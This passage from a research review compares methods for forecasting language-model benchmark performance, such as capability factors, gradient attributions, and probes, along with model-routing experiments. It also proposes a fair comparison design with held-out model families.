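The methods forecast different things, so an AUROC of 0.84 for single answers isn't directly comparable to an error of 5 points on a benchmark score.

| Method | What it forecasts | What it needs from the model | Works for closed models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark factors | Average score | Scores on a few other benchmarks | Yes |
| RepCore | Average score | Answers to 10 to 50 questions | Yes |
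| ABLE | Average score | Gradients on 1,200 questions | Not in the version used to predict scores |
| Correctness probes | Single answers | Activations, and many marked answers for training | No |
| Counterfactual simulation | Single answers to changed prompts | The ability to replace activations, and a known algorithm | No |
| Attention patterns | Which rule a model follows | Attention weights | No |

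Wang and colleagues also tried a version of ABLE that doesn't require gradients. It deletes words and records how the answer probabilities change. They used it to separate related from unrelated models in a sample of eight, but applying it to a closed model would still require the developer to reveal enough about those probabilities.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle. ABLE took 18.5 hours on eight graphics cards for all 239 models, or about five minutes per model. Factor forecasts can take even less, because they often use scores that developers have already published.

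Two experiments on routing, which sends each question to whichever model seems most suitable, come closer to a direct comparison. Wang and colleagues compared a router that used ABLE's lists with one that learned its description of each model from right and wrong answers. The router using ABLE's lists was 67.6% accurate, compared with 66.5% for the other router and 60.5% for always using the best single model. Attributions were therefore about as useful as records of past answers for describing models, though both routers also needed such records to learn which questions suited which models.

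Lugoloobi and colleagues' router subtracts a penalty for cost from each model's predicted chance of success. For example, it would pick a model with an 85% chance and a penalty of 0.02, which scores 0.83, over a more expensive one with a 90% chance and a penalty of 0.10, which scores 0.80. On MATH, the router matched the 92% accuracy of the most expensive option at about 70% lower cost. It also did better than a router that estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty, an approach related to capability factors. But the comparison involved only three models, one of them at three levels of effort, and tested how well the router chose a model for each question, not how well it forecast scores on new tasks.

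### How to compare them fairly

None of these experiments compared forecasts from capability factors, internal measurements, and both combined on the same held-out tasks. A suitable experiment might use 60 open models from at least 12 families, with known parameter counts and training compute. It could compute the factors from 20 benchmarks and forecast performance on another ten. Some of those ten should be published after the researchers have fixed their methods.

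Every method would make the same forecasts where it could, under three conditions:

| Kind of forecast | What the researchers would hide | Main baseline |
|---|---|---|
| New model, known task | One model at a time, then a whole family at a time | Size and compute, plus the family average when relatives remain |
| Known model, nearly new task | All but five models' scores on the task | Size and compute, fitted to those five scores |
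| New model, new task | A whole family and every score on the task | The model's average score on other benchmarks |

In the third condition, factors alone couldn't forecast performance, but probes trained on other tasks could, by averaging their predictions over the new questions.

Researchers should judge forecasts mainly by their absolute error in percentage points, averaged within each task and then across tasks. They should also compare this with the error from guessing each task's average score, since saturated tasks are easy to forecast. To estimate the uncertainty, they should resample whole model families, not single models.

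The combined forecast matters because internal measurements could improve it even if they were no more accurate than factors. Suppose each method's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. Averaging the two forecasts reduces this only to 4.9 points if the errors have a correlation of 0.9, but to 3.9 points if the correlation is 0.2.
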